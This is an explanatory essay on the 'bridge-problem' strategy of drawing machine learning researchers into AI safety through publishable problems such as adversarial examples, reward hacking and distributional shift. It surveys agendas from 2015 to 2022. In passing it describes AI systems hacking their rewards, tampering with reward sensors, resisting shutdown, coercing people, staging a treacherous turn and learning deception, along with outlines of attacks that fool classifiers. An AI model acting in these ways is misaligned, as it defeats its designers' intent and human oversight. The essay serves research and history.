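# The bridge-problem argument for recruiting machine learning researchers into AI safety

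## What is the bridge-problem argument?

The bridge-problem argument is a proposal for recruiting machine learning (ML) researchers, who build computer systems that learn their behaviour from data, into work on the dangers of advanced AI. From about 2015, people who feared that such systems might one day cause a catastrophe saw that few ML researchers worked on the danger, and some concluded that offering researchers technical problems would attract more of them than warnings would. They reasoned that a researcher could take up a problem for ordinary professional reasons if it could be solved and published now, and that if the problem was also related to the long-run danger, the researcher might later do more work on that danger.

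"Bridge problem" is a descriptive label for problems of this kind, but the people who made the case mostly did not use it. Holden Karnofsky wrote of "concrete technical challenges" in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 essay for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The ML researcher Dan Hendrycks hoped to win the field over with "interesting problems", as he put it in an Alignment Newsletter comment on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda he co-wrote. No single text sets out the whole argument, so the six premises below are a reconstruction.

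### The field and its terms

Most academic ML research happens in small groups led by a professor, with doctoral students doing much of the work. Dewey (2017) explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, which described Open Philanthropy's plans for the field, that conferences matter more than journals. Students submit papers to large conferences such as NIPS (now NeurIPS), where other researchers review them and the organisers accept a minority. Acceptances count for a lot when students look for jobs. Reviewers rely on benchmarks, which are shared datasets and scores that show whether a new method beats the old ones. The field's present era began in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest, which was itself a benchmark. Within a few years, deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, went from a fringe interest to the dominant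 method. New topics usually start in the less prestigious one-day workshops that run alongside the main conferences.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Open Philanthropy, describing a fellowship for doctoral students, added that the system should keep doing so even if it becomes much more capable than its designers. Karnofsky gave the example of a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. A far more capable system acting in the real world might find that the surest way to get a high reward was to tamper with the sensor that reports it, and then to stop anyone from switching the system off or undoing the change. This would solve the problem as the programmers specified it, but not in a way anyone wanted. Testing might not reveal the behaviour, because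 only a sophisticated system with wide access to the world could carry it out.

Catastrophic risk means the risk that AI causes civilisation-scale harm, up to human extinction. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 overview with the same title as Karnofsky's essay, distinguished deliberate misuse from the loss of control over a system with a badly specified goal. The bridge-problem argument mostly concerns loss of control, since that is where technical alignment research would help. Its early proponents could think disaster unlikely and still consider it worth preparing for because of the stakes. Karnofsky put the chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution arriving within twenty years at 10% or more, but his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was improbable overall.

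An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an image classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a cat may label it guacamole after someone makes some pixels very slightly lighter and others very slightly darker, in a pattern computed to cause the error. A person still sees the same cat. Nicholas Carlini uses this picture in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* to show that it is easy to make these models perform arbitrarily badly, including in settings that matter, though he grants that nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole. Adversarial examples are part of the wider subject of robustness, which is a model's ability to keep working on unusual, shifted or hostile inputs.

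### The situation around 2015

Very few people worked on alignment at the time. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), almost all such work in 2014 was done at two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which spent $1.75 million between them. Spending roughly doubled in 2015, but at the end of 2016 the largest technical group, MIRI's, still had only seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers on alignment. These figures cover only organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from AI, so they omit mainstream computer scientists whose work, for example on verification, might have proved relevant.

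Hardly any of these people came from ML. MIRI's agenda put little emphasis on deep learning and drew more on mathematics, formal logic and philosophy. Open Philanthropy judged that the risks received very little attention from dedicated researchers, and very little of that from people with substantial ML expertise. It took work to get safety people and ML people to talk to each other. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, recalled that the two were then "very separate communities". She was speaking on *Current Issues in AI Safety*, a panel held by the research organisation FAR.AI.

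On the same panel David Krueger, a professor who had entered ML because of the risk, said that when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached ML researchers they were "very hostile to the idea". His memoir, *Diary of a doomer*, describes his arrival in 2013 at the University of Montreal, one of the world's main centres of deep learning. He expected that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, would be looking forward to humanity's replacement, or would never have thought about the risk. Most had never thought about it. Almost everyone he raised it with mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, attributed the public alarm to people reading too much science fiction. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had begun to warn of the danger in public, but Krueger's colleagues dismissed him as a relic of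 the era before machine learning.

Prominent people outside Montreal also dismissed the worry. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he could see no "realistic path" from the systems of the day to the disasters Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were describing. A year later, Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng had compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars.

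Krueger was involved in the dispute and wrote his account more than a decade later, and evidence from the time suggests that researchers were less hostile to AI safety than he describes. In a 2016 survey of researchers, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 47% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, 11% wanted less, and 41% wanted no change. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Russell as saying that senior people who had never voiced concern in public were privately taking the issue seriously. In 2016 Karnofsky and his colleagues asked to talk to 35 AI and ML researchers, seeking out sceptics in particular, and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though a few well-known researchers whom they suspected of being sceptics declined to talk.

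These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Most of the researchers Karnofsky's team met had spent little time on the question, as had those Krueger met in Montreal. So a loud minority was hostile, while a larger number had no settled view and no particular reason to form one. Some engaged only because the press had made the subject awkward to avoid. *Machine learning futures* (2016) describes a conversation at the 2014 NIPS banquet in which several researchers agreed that they should join the public debate because otherwise somebody else would speak for them. By 2016, Krueger says, open mockery had mostly given way to polite indifference. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and go back to talking about computer vision.

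The bridge-problem argument is better suited to researchers who are indifferent to AI risk than to those who are hostile to concerns about it. Someone who has considered the danger and rejected it will not change their mind because a related problem is interesting, but someone who has never had reason to think about it might. Agreeing that alignment matters was also not enough to make researchers prioritise it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a much later and larger survey, found that 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not in general think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

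### The six premises

1. Making advanced AI safe needs many skilled ML researchers. Hendrycks spoke of thousands, and wanted more than a third of the ML research community to work on safety. Dewey thought that the people with the right abilities were already in academic AI and ML, so the task was to interest them and not to train a new profession from nothing.

2. Incentives keep those researchers from problems they cannot publish on. Karnofsky wrote that the field, "culturally and institutionally", gave people little reason to engage with the risks. A doctoral student who spends two years on a question that reviewers consider science fiction may leave with no papers and poor prospects, whatever the student privately believes.

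3. Some publishable problems lie close to alignment. Adversarial examples were a leading candidate. Dewey showed his audience a picture of a panda, altered to fool a classifier, as a simple case of misalignment: the designers wanted the network to sort images as people do, and it did something else. He added that this fragility was not the full picture. Hendrycks proposed a tighter link. If one model's score stands in for what people want, and a second, powerful system works to raise that score, then the second system is in effect searching for the first model's mistakes, just as an attacker would.

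4. Conference acceptance makes the subject respectable. Once papers on safety pass ordinary peer review, a student can cite them and a professor can supervise more of them. Krueger credits the agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and an early conference workshop, both from 2016, with bringing the subject "some legitimacy".

5. Work on these problems trains people in useful skills. Someone who has spent years breaking models, or building defences and watching them fail, should have habits of mind that suit work on more dangerous systems.

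6. Enough of these people later cross over, meaning that they take up work on catastrophic risk after first working on a bridge problem for other reasons.

How many recruits are enough depends on how many researchers the work needs according to the first premise. Suppose a bridge problem attracts 2,000 researchers and one in a hundred moves into AI safety. Those twenty recruits would have outnumbered MIRI's research fellows at the end of 2016 by almost three to one, so even this low rate could have changed the field then. But twenty is very few compared with the thousands that Hendrycks wanted.

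### Useful in itself, or a means of recruiting

Proponents of the argument often claimed two different benefits together. Karnofsky, for example, wrote in a single sentence that solutions to near-term problems might directly reduce the risk of accidents or serve as stepping stones to techniques that would, and that the work might also build up the community of people who would deal with the longer-term risks. Someone can accept either claim without the other, and which premises matter most depends on which claim they accept.

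| Premise | If the bridge work is itself useful | If it is only a means of recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety needs many ML researchers | Needed | Needed |
| 2. Incentives keep them from unpublishable problems | Needed only to justify preferring publishable problems to more important ones | Needed; otherwise direct recruitment would do |
| 3. Some publishable problems lie close to alignment | Needed in a strong form: results must carry over to advanced systems | Needed in a weak form: the problem must lead people towards the subject |
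| 4. Conference acceptance brings respectability | Not needed, provided the papers get published | Needed if fear for their reputations is what holds people back |
| 5. The work teaches useful skills | Not needed | Needed, unless ordinary ML training is enough |
| 6. Enough people cross over | Not needed | Indispensable |

If work on robustness makes advanced systems safer, it does so whatever the researcher thinks about extinction. A doctoral student who finds the idea of catastrophic risk absurd still contributes by publishing a defence that works. This version of the argument depends almost entirely on how closely the bridge problem resembles the real one. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* gives one reason to think the resemblance matters. It warns that many alignment proposals will fail if advanced systems remain open to attack, as even a superhuman game-playing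 program has proved to be.

Under the recruiting version of the argument, the strategy can succeed even if every defence against adversarial examples turns out to be worthless, if a few dozen of the people who built them move on to alignment and do it well. But it then depends on what people choose to do next in their careers, which proponents of the argument could hope for but not control. Working through a bridge problem also has to yield more or better researchers than the same effort spent on direct recruitment, which means arguing openly that AI may cause a catastrophe.

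The two versions are partly linked in practice. Karnofsky thought that supporting a growing field could be worthwhile even if the particular research produced nothing useful, but added that the field would grow best if the people in it were doing "good and plausibly useful work". That seems right, because able researchers quickly notice when a problem's only purpose is to recruit them. A bridge problem probably needs some plausible direct use to attract them.

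Checking whether the work was useful in itself takes different evidence from checking whether it recruited researchers into AI safety. The first would require finding out whether methods developed on image classifiers made later, more powerful systems safer. The second would require tracking what the researchers went on to study. The most visible fact about adversarial examples is the volume of research, which settles neither question. Carlini speaks of hundreds and thousands of papers on defences. That is good evidence that ML researchers will work in large numbers on a publishable problem, but it doesn't show whether the defences held or what their inventors did next.

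## How did the research agendas of 2015 to 2017 make the case?

### The 2015 open letter

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a private conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers and people from other disciplines who were thinking about the technology's effects. The meeting produced a set of research priorities, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). On 11 January the institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). More than 70 people had signed it when it came out, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The total later passed 11,000.

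Signatories of the letter agreed only that AI was progressing steadily, that people should study how to get its benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls", and that there were "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". The letter contains nothing about extinction or superintelligence, so Nick Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky could sign it alongside Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and a vocal sceptic about long-term risk. Yoshua Bengio signed too, although Krueger remembered him blaming the public alarm on science fiction. The signatures are therefore good evidence that senior researchers accepted safety as a fair subject for research, but poor evidence that they feared a catastrophe.

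Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave the details in an attached document of the same name. They listed short-term and long-term priorities separately, and divided the computer science in both lists under the same four headings.

| Heading | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: proving that a system meets its specification | Mathematically checked software for safety-critical machines such as self-driving cars | Proofs about systems that repeatedly rewrite themselves, which run into Gödel's incompleteness theorems |
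| Validity: making sure that a system which meets its specification does nothing unwanted | A robot vacuum cleaner, told to clean up as much dirt as possible, that dumps its dirt out and cleans it up again | Highly capable systems that take control of their own reward signal |
| Security: preventing manipulation by outsiders | Detecting intrusions and malware | "Containers" for systems that might themselves be the attacker |
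| Control: keeping people able to intervene | Handing control between an automated car and its driver | Systems that do not resist people who want to switch them off or repurpose them |

The shared headings made the long-term problems look like harder versions of familiar ones. But Russell and colleagues also asked for research beyond the short-term work, aimed at systems that could outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They defended the expense by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down. They answered people who were confident that such systems would never arrive by pointing out that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

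Only a small part of this agenda was meant for ML researchers. Much of it came from formal verification, logic and decision theory, and some items were MIRI's own topics. Neither list included adversarial examples. The most direct request to ML researchers was to study how a model's learned version of a human concept might fail in radically new situations, and to concentrate on the failures that would matter most in very capable systems.

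On 15 January, Elon Musk announced $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's proposals, as Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported. This was more than five times what MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute spent together in 2014. The money gave academics who had no view on superintelligence an ordinary reason to apply. One grant went to Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley, and supported his work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the following year.

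### Steinhardt's two questions

Jacob Steinhardt, an ML doctoral student at Stanford who had signed the letter, wrote *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) for his fellow researchers. He asked whether AI deserved as much safety engineering as a bridge, and then whether it needed further precautions.

He answered yes to the first and expected little disagreement from his colleagues. The models of the day were opaque and fragile when conditions changed. He cited a program for picking out names in text that was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked much the same. Researchers could say very little in advance about when a model trained in one situation would work in another. He wrote that they were doing very little about this compared with their work on making models more capable.

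Steinhardt tentatively answered yes to the second question. He considered only harms that could affect a large fraction of the world's population. These included cyber-attacks on internet-connected machines and a highly capable system that gains power while pursuing too narrow a goal. He argued that such a system was possible because it is easier to give a system knowledge than values. A system can notice when a false belief leads it to make wrong predictions, but it may never encounter evidence that it has learned the wrong values.

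From this he drew a research problem that an ML theorist would recognise. Nobody can supply reliable labelled examples of what people value, because people are often wrong about their own values and frequently act against them. An algorithm would have to infer values from indirect and faulty evidence, a setting ML researchers call weak supervision. Steinhardt proposed studying when such an algorithm is guaranteed to recover the quantity it is meant to infer. A researcher could work on that question without any interest in catastrophes, but Steinhardt had told his readers why he was asking it. The essay therefore combined a bridge problem with direct recruitment, and he gave no sign of seeing the two as alternatives.

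When Open Philanthropy interviewed Steinhardt during its own investigation of AI risk, it asked about a different sort of problem. It was looking for computer security research that attracted little investment because it might not matter soon, but that would be useful to start now because it might take decades. A funder has good reason to look for work that nobody else will pay for, while someone recruiting ML researchers has reason to look for problems that already bring professional rewards. These aims can conflict, since a problem with obvious near-term uses is easier to recruit for but also more likely to be worked on without a philanthropist's help.

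### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In June 2016 Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and two colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the agenda that made the case to ML researchers in their own terms. Three of the six worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from the poor design of real AI systems. They chose five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

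The first is avoiding negative side effects. Suppose the robot gets a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective gives it no reason to avoid it. A designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but could not list everything else the robot should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version measures how far the room is from its starting state, but a robot with that penalty would try to prevent all change, including changes people make. A better baseline is how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that carries on. As a first experiment, they suggested a toy world in which an agent must move a block past randomly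 placed vases without being told to avoid them.

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might turn off its cameras, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up might make more messes to clean. If the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, because a clean office usually takes a lot of it, the robot may pour the bleach down the drain. This problem was the closest to Karnofsky's example of a system that tampers with its own reward sensor, and researchers had so far studied it mostly in theory.

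Scalable oversight concerns objectives that are impractical to check often. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. It could ask the people in the office about every object, but that would make it too much trouble to use. Amodei and colleagues framed this as a modified form of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time and has to work out the rest. They proposed starting with simple control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and showing the agent its reward in a random 10% of attempts. If it learned nearly as fast as an agent that always saw the reward, researchers could move on to Atari games.

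The fourth problem, safe exploration, arises because a system that learns by trial and error may try something dangerous. The robot may experiment with different ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground, but they cannot list every danger in advance for a system that runs a power grid. Amodei and colleagues called this arguably the most studied of their problems and suggested a benchmark made up of test environments with many different hazards.

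The last problem is robustness to distributional shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it handles in use. A robot trained in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash somebody's pet. One standard remedy gives each training example *x* a weight of *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), where *p*₀ is the probability of *x* in training and *p*\* is its probability in use. Examples typical of the new setting then count for more. The method assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in both settings. Nobody can test that assumption without labelled data from the new setting, so the model may fail without anyone noticing. The proposed project was a speech recogniser whose confidence would still match its accuracy on noisy speech or unfamiliar accents.

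A doctoral student could have started on most of these experiments straight away, and several would have produced the benchmark scores that reviewers look for. This is good evidence for the premise that publishable problems exist near alignment. However, the problems with the largest literatures, exploration and distributional shift, were also the ones that ML researchers already had reasons to study. A student looking for the easiest route to a paper would probably not have started with reward hacking.

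### Catastrophic risk and adversarial examples in the agenda

Amodei and colleagues acknowledged worries about superintelligence in their introduction and then set them aside. They wrote that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios, but that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They named Bostrom's institute and MIRI in a short section on related work, under the heading "Futurist Community", and said their own practical focus was likely to help against both short-term and long-term risks. In their conclusion, they said that the risk of larger accidents was hard to gauge but worth preparing for.

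"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still raised long-term concerns in its technical sections. Its discussion of reward hacking, for example, noted that when a system's reward depends on a person, the system may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. The paper also cited work on systems that do not stop people from shutting them down. Readers who knew Bostrom's arguments would have recognised both points, but others could have read them as engineering problems.

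Adversarial examples played a minor part in this argument. Amodei and colleagues treated them as a cause of reward hacking, not as one of the five problems or as part of robustness, where a later reader would expect them. Some goals are too abstract to write as a formula, so a designer may train a neural network to assess whether the system has achieved them. Adversarial examples can fool that network, and a system optimizing for a higher score may find them without any human attacker. Hendrycks later linked adversarial examples to alignment in the same way.

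"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested existing defences as one possible remedy, including adversarial training, which means training a network on the inputs that fool it. It also warned that adversarial examples were "just one manifestation of reward hacking", so resisting them could solve only part of the problem. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could close its eyes, even if the system judging its images never misclassified one. This makes adversarial examples a plausible bridge problem, but the agenda gives no reason to prefer them to its five main problems.

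### Reception and motives

Christiano and Greg Brockman announced the paper in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). They said that many ML researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet, and they hoped the problems would "inspire more people to work on AI safety research". They stated the recruiting aim plainly, but didn't distinguish between people who would work on near-term accidents and people who would go on to work on catastrophic risk.

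Karnofsky (2016) wrote a short post for Open Philanthropy, also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommending the paper to anyone who wanted to judge whether reducing the risks of advanced AI was tractable. He added that the paper showed the sort of research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. He therefore presented the paper as an answer to long-term risk, although its authors had mostly avoided discussing that risk. His enthusiasm is weak evidence of how the wider field received the paper, because four of the six authors were, as he disclosed, friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy.

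That August, Amodei told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that the reaction had been more positive than he expected, in a podcast interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. He cited Etzioni's comment to the press: "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought that sceptics like Etzioni had mainly objected to the vagueness of long-term risk, because nobody could tell them how to work on it. The new paper posed the problem so that a researcher could "sit down and write a paper on it".

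This is the second premise of the bridge-problem argument, and Amodei was well placed to observe it, but the evidence is thin. He was describing the reception of his own paper two months after it appeared. Etzioni had also signed the 2015 letter, so his praise does not show that concrete problems had changed his mind.

Amodei credited publishability for the paper's appeal to other people, but he gave different reasons for writing it. At Baidu and Google he had seen speech recognisers that did very well on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers but terribly on anyone else. He had also seen Google's photo software label Black people as gorillas. He found the research on such failures scattered and often out of date. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky too and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to work on systems that existed or soon would.

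Amodei's main reason for studying present systems was what he called "the empirical feedback loop". A researcher suspects that a system has a fault, tests it, finds the suspicion was partly right, and tries again. Nobody could do that with a superintelligent system. Amodei believed Bostrom's scenarios were roughly what would happen if a system more powerful than people had the problems described in his own paper, and he hoped that studying those problems in present systems would "shed light on the longer-term issues".

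That is an argument about how to do good research, and it would apply even if every ML researcher were already worried about extinction. It would fail if the faults of weak systems revealed little about those of powerful ones. The recruiting argument could still hold in that case, provided the researchers who had come to work on weak systems were willing to change direction. Later writers who cite *Concrete Problems* as a successful piece of recruitment credit it with something its lead author treated as secondary.

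Amodei said that too few people had been working on safety a year earlier, and that several had approached him about it since he moved to OpenAI. He expected growth to follow from "the usual dynamic", in which interesting results attract more researchers. But he was content for a large fraction of the field to leave the subject to others, and said that his main goal was "to get some good technical research done". Baum was more enthusiastic about the paper as a way of reaching people, and praised it for appealing both to those who worried about superintelligence and to those who built current systems. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* two months later, Baum (2016) wrote that many AI researchers had reacted badly to talk of superintelligence, which one prominent critic had called a distraction from the real problems of existing AI.

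MIRI had made nearly the opposite choice. It also simplified the alignment problem to make progress, but Steinhardt's essay explained that it did this by imagining systems with unlimited computing power or easily specified goals and hoping to extend the results to realistic cases later. This let MIRI's researchers study difficulties that existing systems were too weak to show, but without the feedback that Amodei wanted. MIRI also had no plan to win over the ML field. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that MIRI was gathering people to do the research themselves, not to influence someone else. He doubted that anyone could make a powerful system safe after it had been built without regard to safety. If he was right, more researchers trained on ordinary ML systems would be of limited help. Soares (2017), MIRI's executive director, was still introducing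 it to an audience at Google as a group "thinking in the long term" about AI.

### OpenAI's case for adversarial examples

Adversarial examples, previously a supporting part of the argument, became central to it in February 2017. Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and four colleagues wrote in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) that adversarial examples were a good subject because they were "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could make progress on soon, but that was hard enough to need serious research.

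"Attacking Machine Learning with Adversarial Examples", a 2017 OpenAI post, granted that people usually associate AI safety with the harder question of how to align systems far more intelligent than humans. It argued that adversarial examples show that simple present-day systems already behave in unintended ways. In one example, a classifier mistook a panda for a gibbon. In another, a classifier labelled a printed picture of a washer as a safe, even when the picture was photographed with a phone. In a third, an attacker changed the screen too slightly for a person to notice, and a Pong-playing agent moved its paddle down when it should have moved up.

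The post also explained why the problem was hard, using a failed type of defence called gradient masking. An attacker usually works out which small changes to an image would raise the probability of the wrong label, then makes them. A defender can try to hide this information, for instance by having the model report only its top label, without probabilities. But the model still makes the same mistakes. The attacker can feed it chosen images, record the labels, train a substitute model to imitate it, and find adversarial examples for the substitute. These often fool the original too. Goodfellow and his colleagues reported that the two best defences, adversarial training and defensive distillation, had both ended up hiding information in this way. They added that an attacker with more computing power could break both.

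This was an attractive challenge for an ambitious researcher because the attacks were easy to demonstrate and the known defences did not work. Goodfellow and Papernot had also released a free software library, cleverhans, for anyone who wanted to try. The authors encouraged ML researchers to get involved, without asking them to accept any claim about catastrophe, and invited those interested to apply for jobs at OpenAI.

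Adversarial examples had a looser link to alignment than the problems in *Concrete Problems* did. Goodfellow and his colleagues relied on the fact that both involve a gap between what designers intend and what a system does, which is also true of most software bugs. A classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon doesn't benefit from the error, and it makes the error because someone else searched for an input that would cause it. The danger in *Concrete Problems* came from a system that would search for errors itself because it benefited from them. Researchers could spend years defending image classifiers against human attackers without studying such a system. Whether their work would still help with alignment depended on how far the defences carried over, and no reliable defences existed in early 2017.

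## How did later agendas and ML safety courses make it?

### Unsolved Problems in ML Safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) updated the case to suit a field that had changed a good deal since 2016. Language models such as GPT-3 had picked up abilities that nobody had set out to teach them, including arithmetic. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote the paper with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt, by then at Berkeley. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the four presented their paper as an expanded version of its list of problems, with five years' hindsight.

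Most of their opening examples came from older technologies. A report for the US Department of Defense found that engineers make about 75% of the most safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. The designers of the internet gave no thought to security, and decades of patches have not made up for it. Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors, and 346 people died in two crashes. A reader could accept all this and agree that ML researchers should start on safety early without having any opinion about superintelligence.

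The authors then sorted their problems under four headings. Robustness means withstanding attackers and rare events. Monitoring means spotting hazards, for example by checking that when a model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Alignment covers teaching models human values and preventing reward hacking, as when a program got a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way and ramming other boats. Systemic safety means using ML to reduce dangers in the wider world that could cause AI systems to fail or be misused, such as cyber-attacks and poor decisions by political leaders. For each problem, the authors explained why it mattered and listed projects, many of them benchmarks or new training methods that a doctoral student could turn into a paper.

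Adversarial examples, which Amodei and colleagues had treated in 2016 as one cause of reward hacking, now had their own section under the first heading. But an appendix on choosing a problem rated twelve problems from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability, and adversarial robustness had the lowest total, five. It scored two for importance, two for tractability, and one for neglectedness because it was already among the ten most researched topics at the leading conferences. Anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the use of ML for cybersecurity each totaled eight.

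The authors did not add up the scores, and they called the table a rough sketch. They noted that a crowded problem can have neglected parts, such as defending against unforeseen kinds of attack. They also suggested that newcomers might do more good on popular, "shovel-ready" problems than on ones that were stuck for lack of ideas. This advice implies that adversarial robustness is better as a first problem than as a long-term focus. That fits the bridge-problem argument well, although the appendix contains nothing about when or how a newcomer should move on.

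### What Hendrycks left out

Hendrycks explained his strategy in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, whose readers already followed alignment research. The comment is the plainest statement of the bridge-problem argument by anyone who acted on it. He wanted to bring in a third of the field, and he planned to do it with interesting problems and prestige instead of "alignment philosophy arguments".

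He also described what he had kept out of the paper. He and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, because most academics and many people in industry would not consider research only about AGI. They kept existential risk implicit, hinted at it, or wrote "permanent catastrophe" instead. When they discussed systems that develop their own goals, they borrowed from systems theory because Hendrycks expected other researchers to find that more convincing. He then went through each problem and gave the newsletter's readers the reasons he had left out.

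| Problem | An example given to ML researchers | Hendrycks's reason for the newsletter's readers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events (robustness) | A self-driving car has to know that a stop sign held upside down by a traffic officer does not count | A powerful system that goes wrong in a new situation could start pursuing the wrong thing with full force |
| Hidden functions (monitoring) | A face recogniser guarding a building lets in anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery | Similar methods might prevent a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until nobody can stop it |
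| Clarifying values (alignment) | People have not settled how to deal fairly with the economic effects of automation | Humanity could lock in bad values for good, or spread an unnoticed moral catastrophe across the cosmos |
| Cybersecurity (systemic safety) | Automated attacks could destroy power grids | Thieves could spread powerful models, which may be worse than spreading nuclear weapons |

The paper did raise some of these concerns. It warned that advanced systems might learn to deceive people because deception wins approval, and its appendix defined importance by the risk of permanent catastrophe. The comment, published in an alignment newsletter, was also public from the start. This matters for whether the omission was honest, although an ML researcher who came across the paper at a conference had no particular reason to look for the comment there.

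Hendrycks gave two reasons for starting with familiar risks. The first was that agendas only about AGI would not win enough of the field's attention in time. The second was that researchers who would not act on existing risks would be even harder to persuade about unprecedented ones. He offered no evidence for the second claim. It is plausible, but researchers who get used to working on familiar risks may also be content to keep doing so.

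Much of his case would hold even if nobody switched to working on catastrophic risk. He thought that safe systems would need many small improvements made quickly, far more than "a few card-carrying x-risk researchers" could produce. So he urged the alignment community to stop sneering at people who worked on problems with near-term uses, and to welcome able researchers who had no interest in effective altruism, a movement that many people worried about AI risk belonged to.

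### The same problems for readers who accepted the risk

In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. The fifth, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, covered many of the same problems for readers who already took existential risk seriously. In it they repeated that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. They also included objections to each problem and considered whether work on it would have capabilities externalities, or unintended gains in a model's general ability.

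Adversarial robustness shows how the two accounts differ. The attackers in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* were at first people. A company may use a neural network to detect malware or intruders, and if an attacker can fool the network, the protection fails. The authors wrote that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks and that most research made the problem too simple. In the usual setting, the attacker adds a change δ to an input *x* and tries to make the model misclassify *x* + δ, while keeping the size of the change below a small limit:

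‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The subscript *p* sets how to measure the size of a change. If *p* is infinity, for example, no single pixel may change by more than ε. But someone disguising malware doesn't need to keep the change small, as long as the detector misses it. The paper therefore called for defences against visible changes and against attacks the defender has not seen before. It added only several pages later, under alignment, that the attacker might be another AI system looking for errors in a learned measure of what people want.

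Hendrycks and Woodside began with that second attacker. They argued that if the learned measure became hard enough to exploit, doing what people want might become the easier way to get a high score. They also thought that systems that monitor for destructive behaviour would have to withstand attempts to fool them.

This gave the risk community a reason to care about altered photographs. Attacks on image classifiers are especially strong because pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker can calculate which small changes will do the most damage. Text is made of separate words, and attacks on it were weaker at the time. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that images therefore gave a more direct view of how to defend against a powerful optimiser. They also reported the main objection, that little knowledge seemed to carry over between work on images and work on text. This objection is serious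 because it was already clear by 2022 that the most capable systems worked mainly with text.

The two audiences also had reason to react differently to the same experimental result. Adversarial training, the standard defence, made image classifiers much less accurate on ordinary pictures. For an engineer this was a drawback, and Hendrycks and Woodside listed it as one. But it also meant that many researchers could work on robustness with little risk of accidentally making AI more powerful, which the post counted as an advantage of working on the problem.

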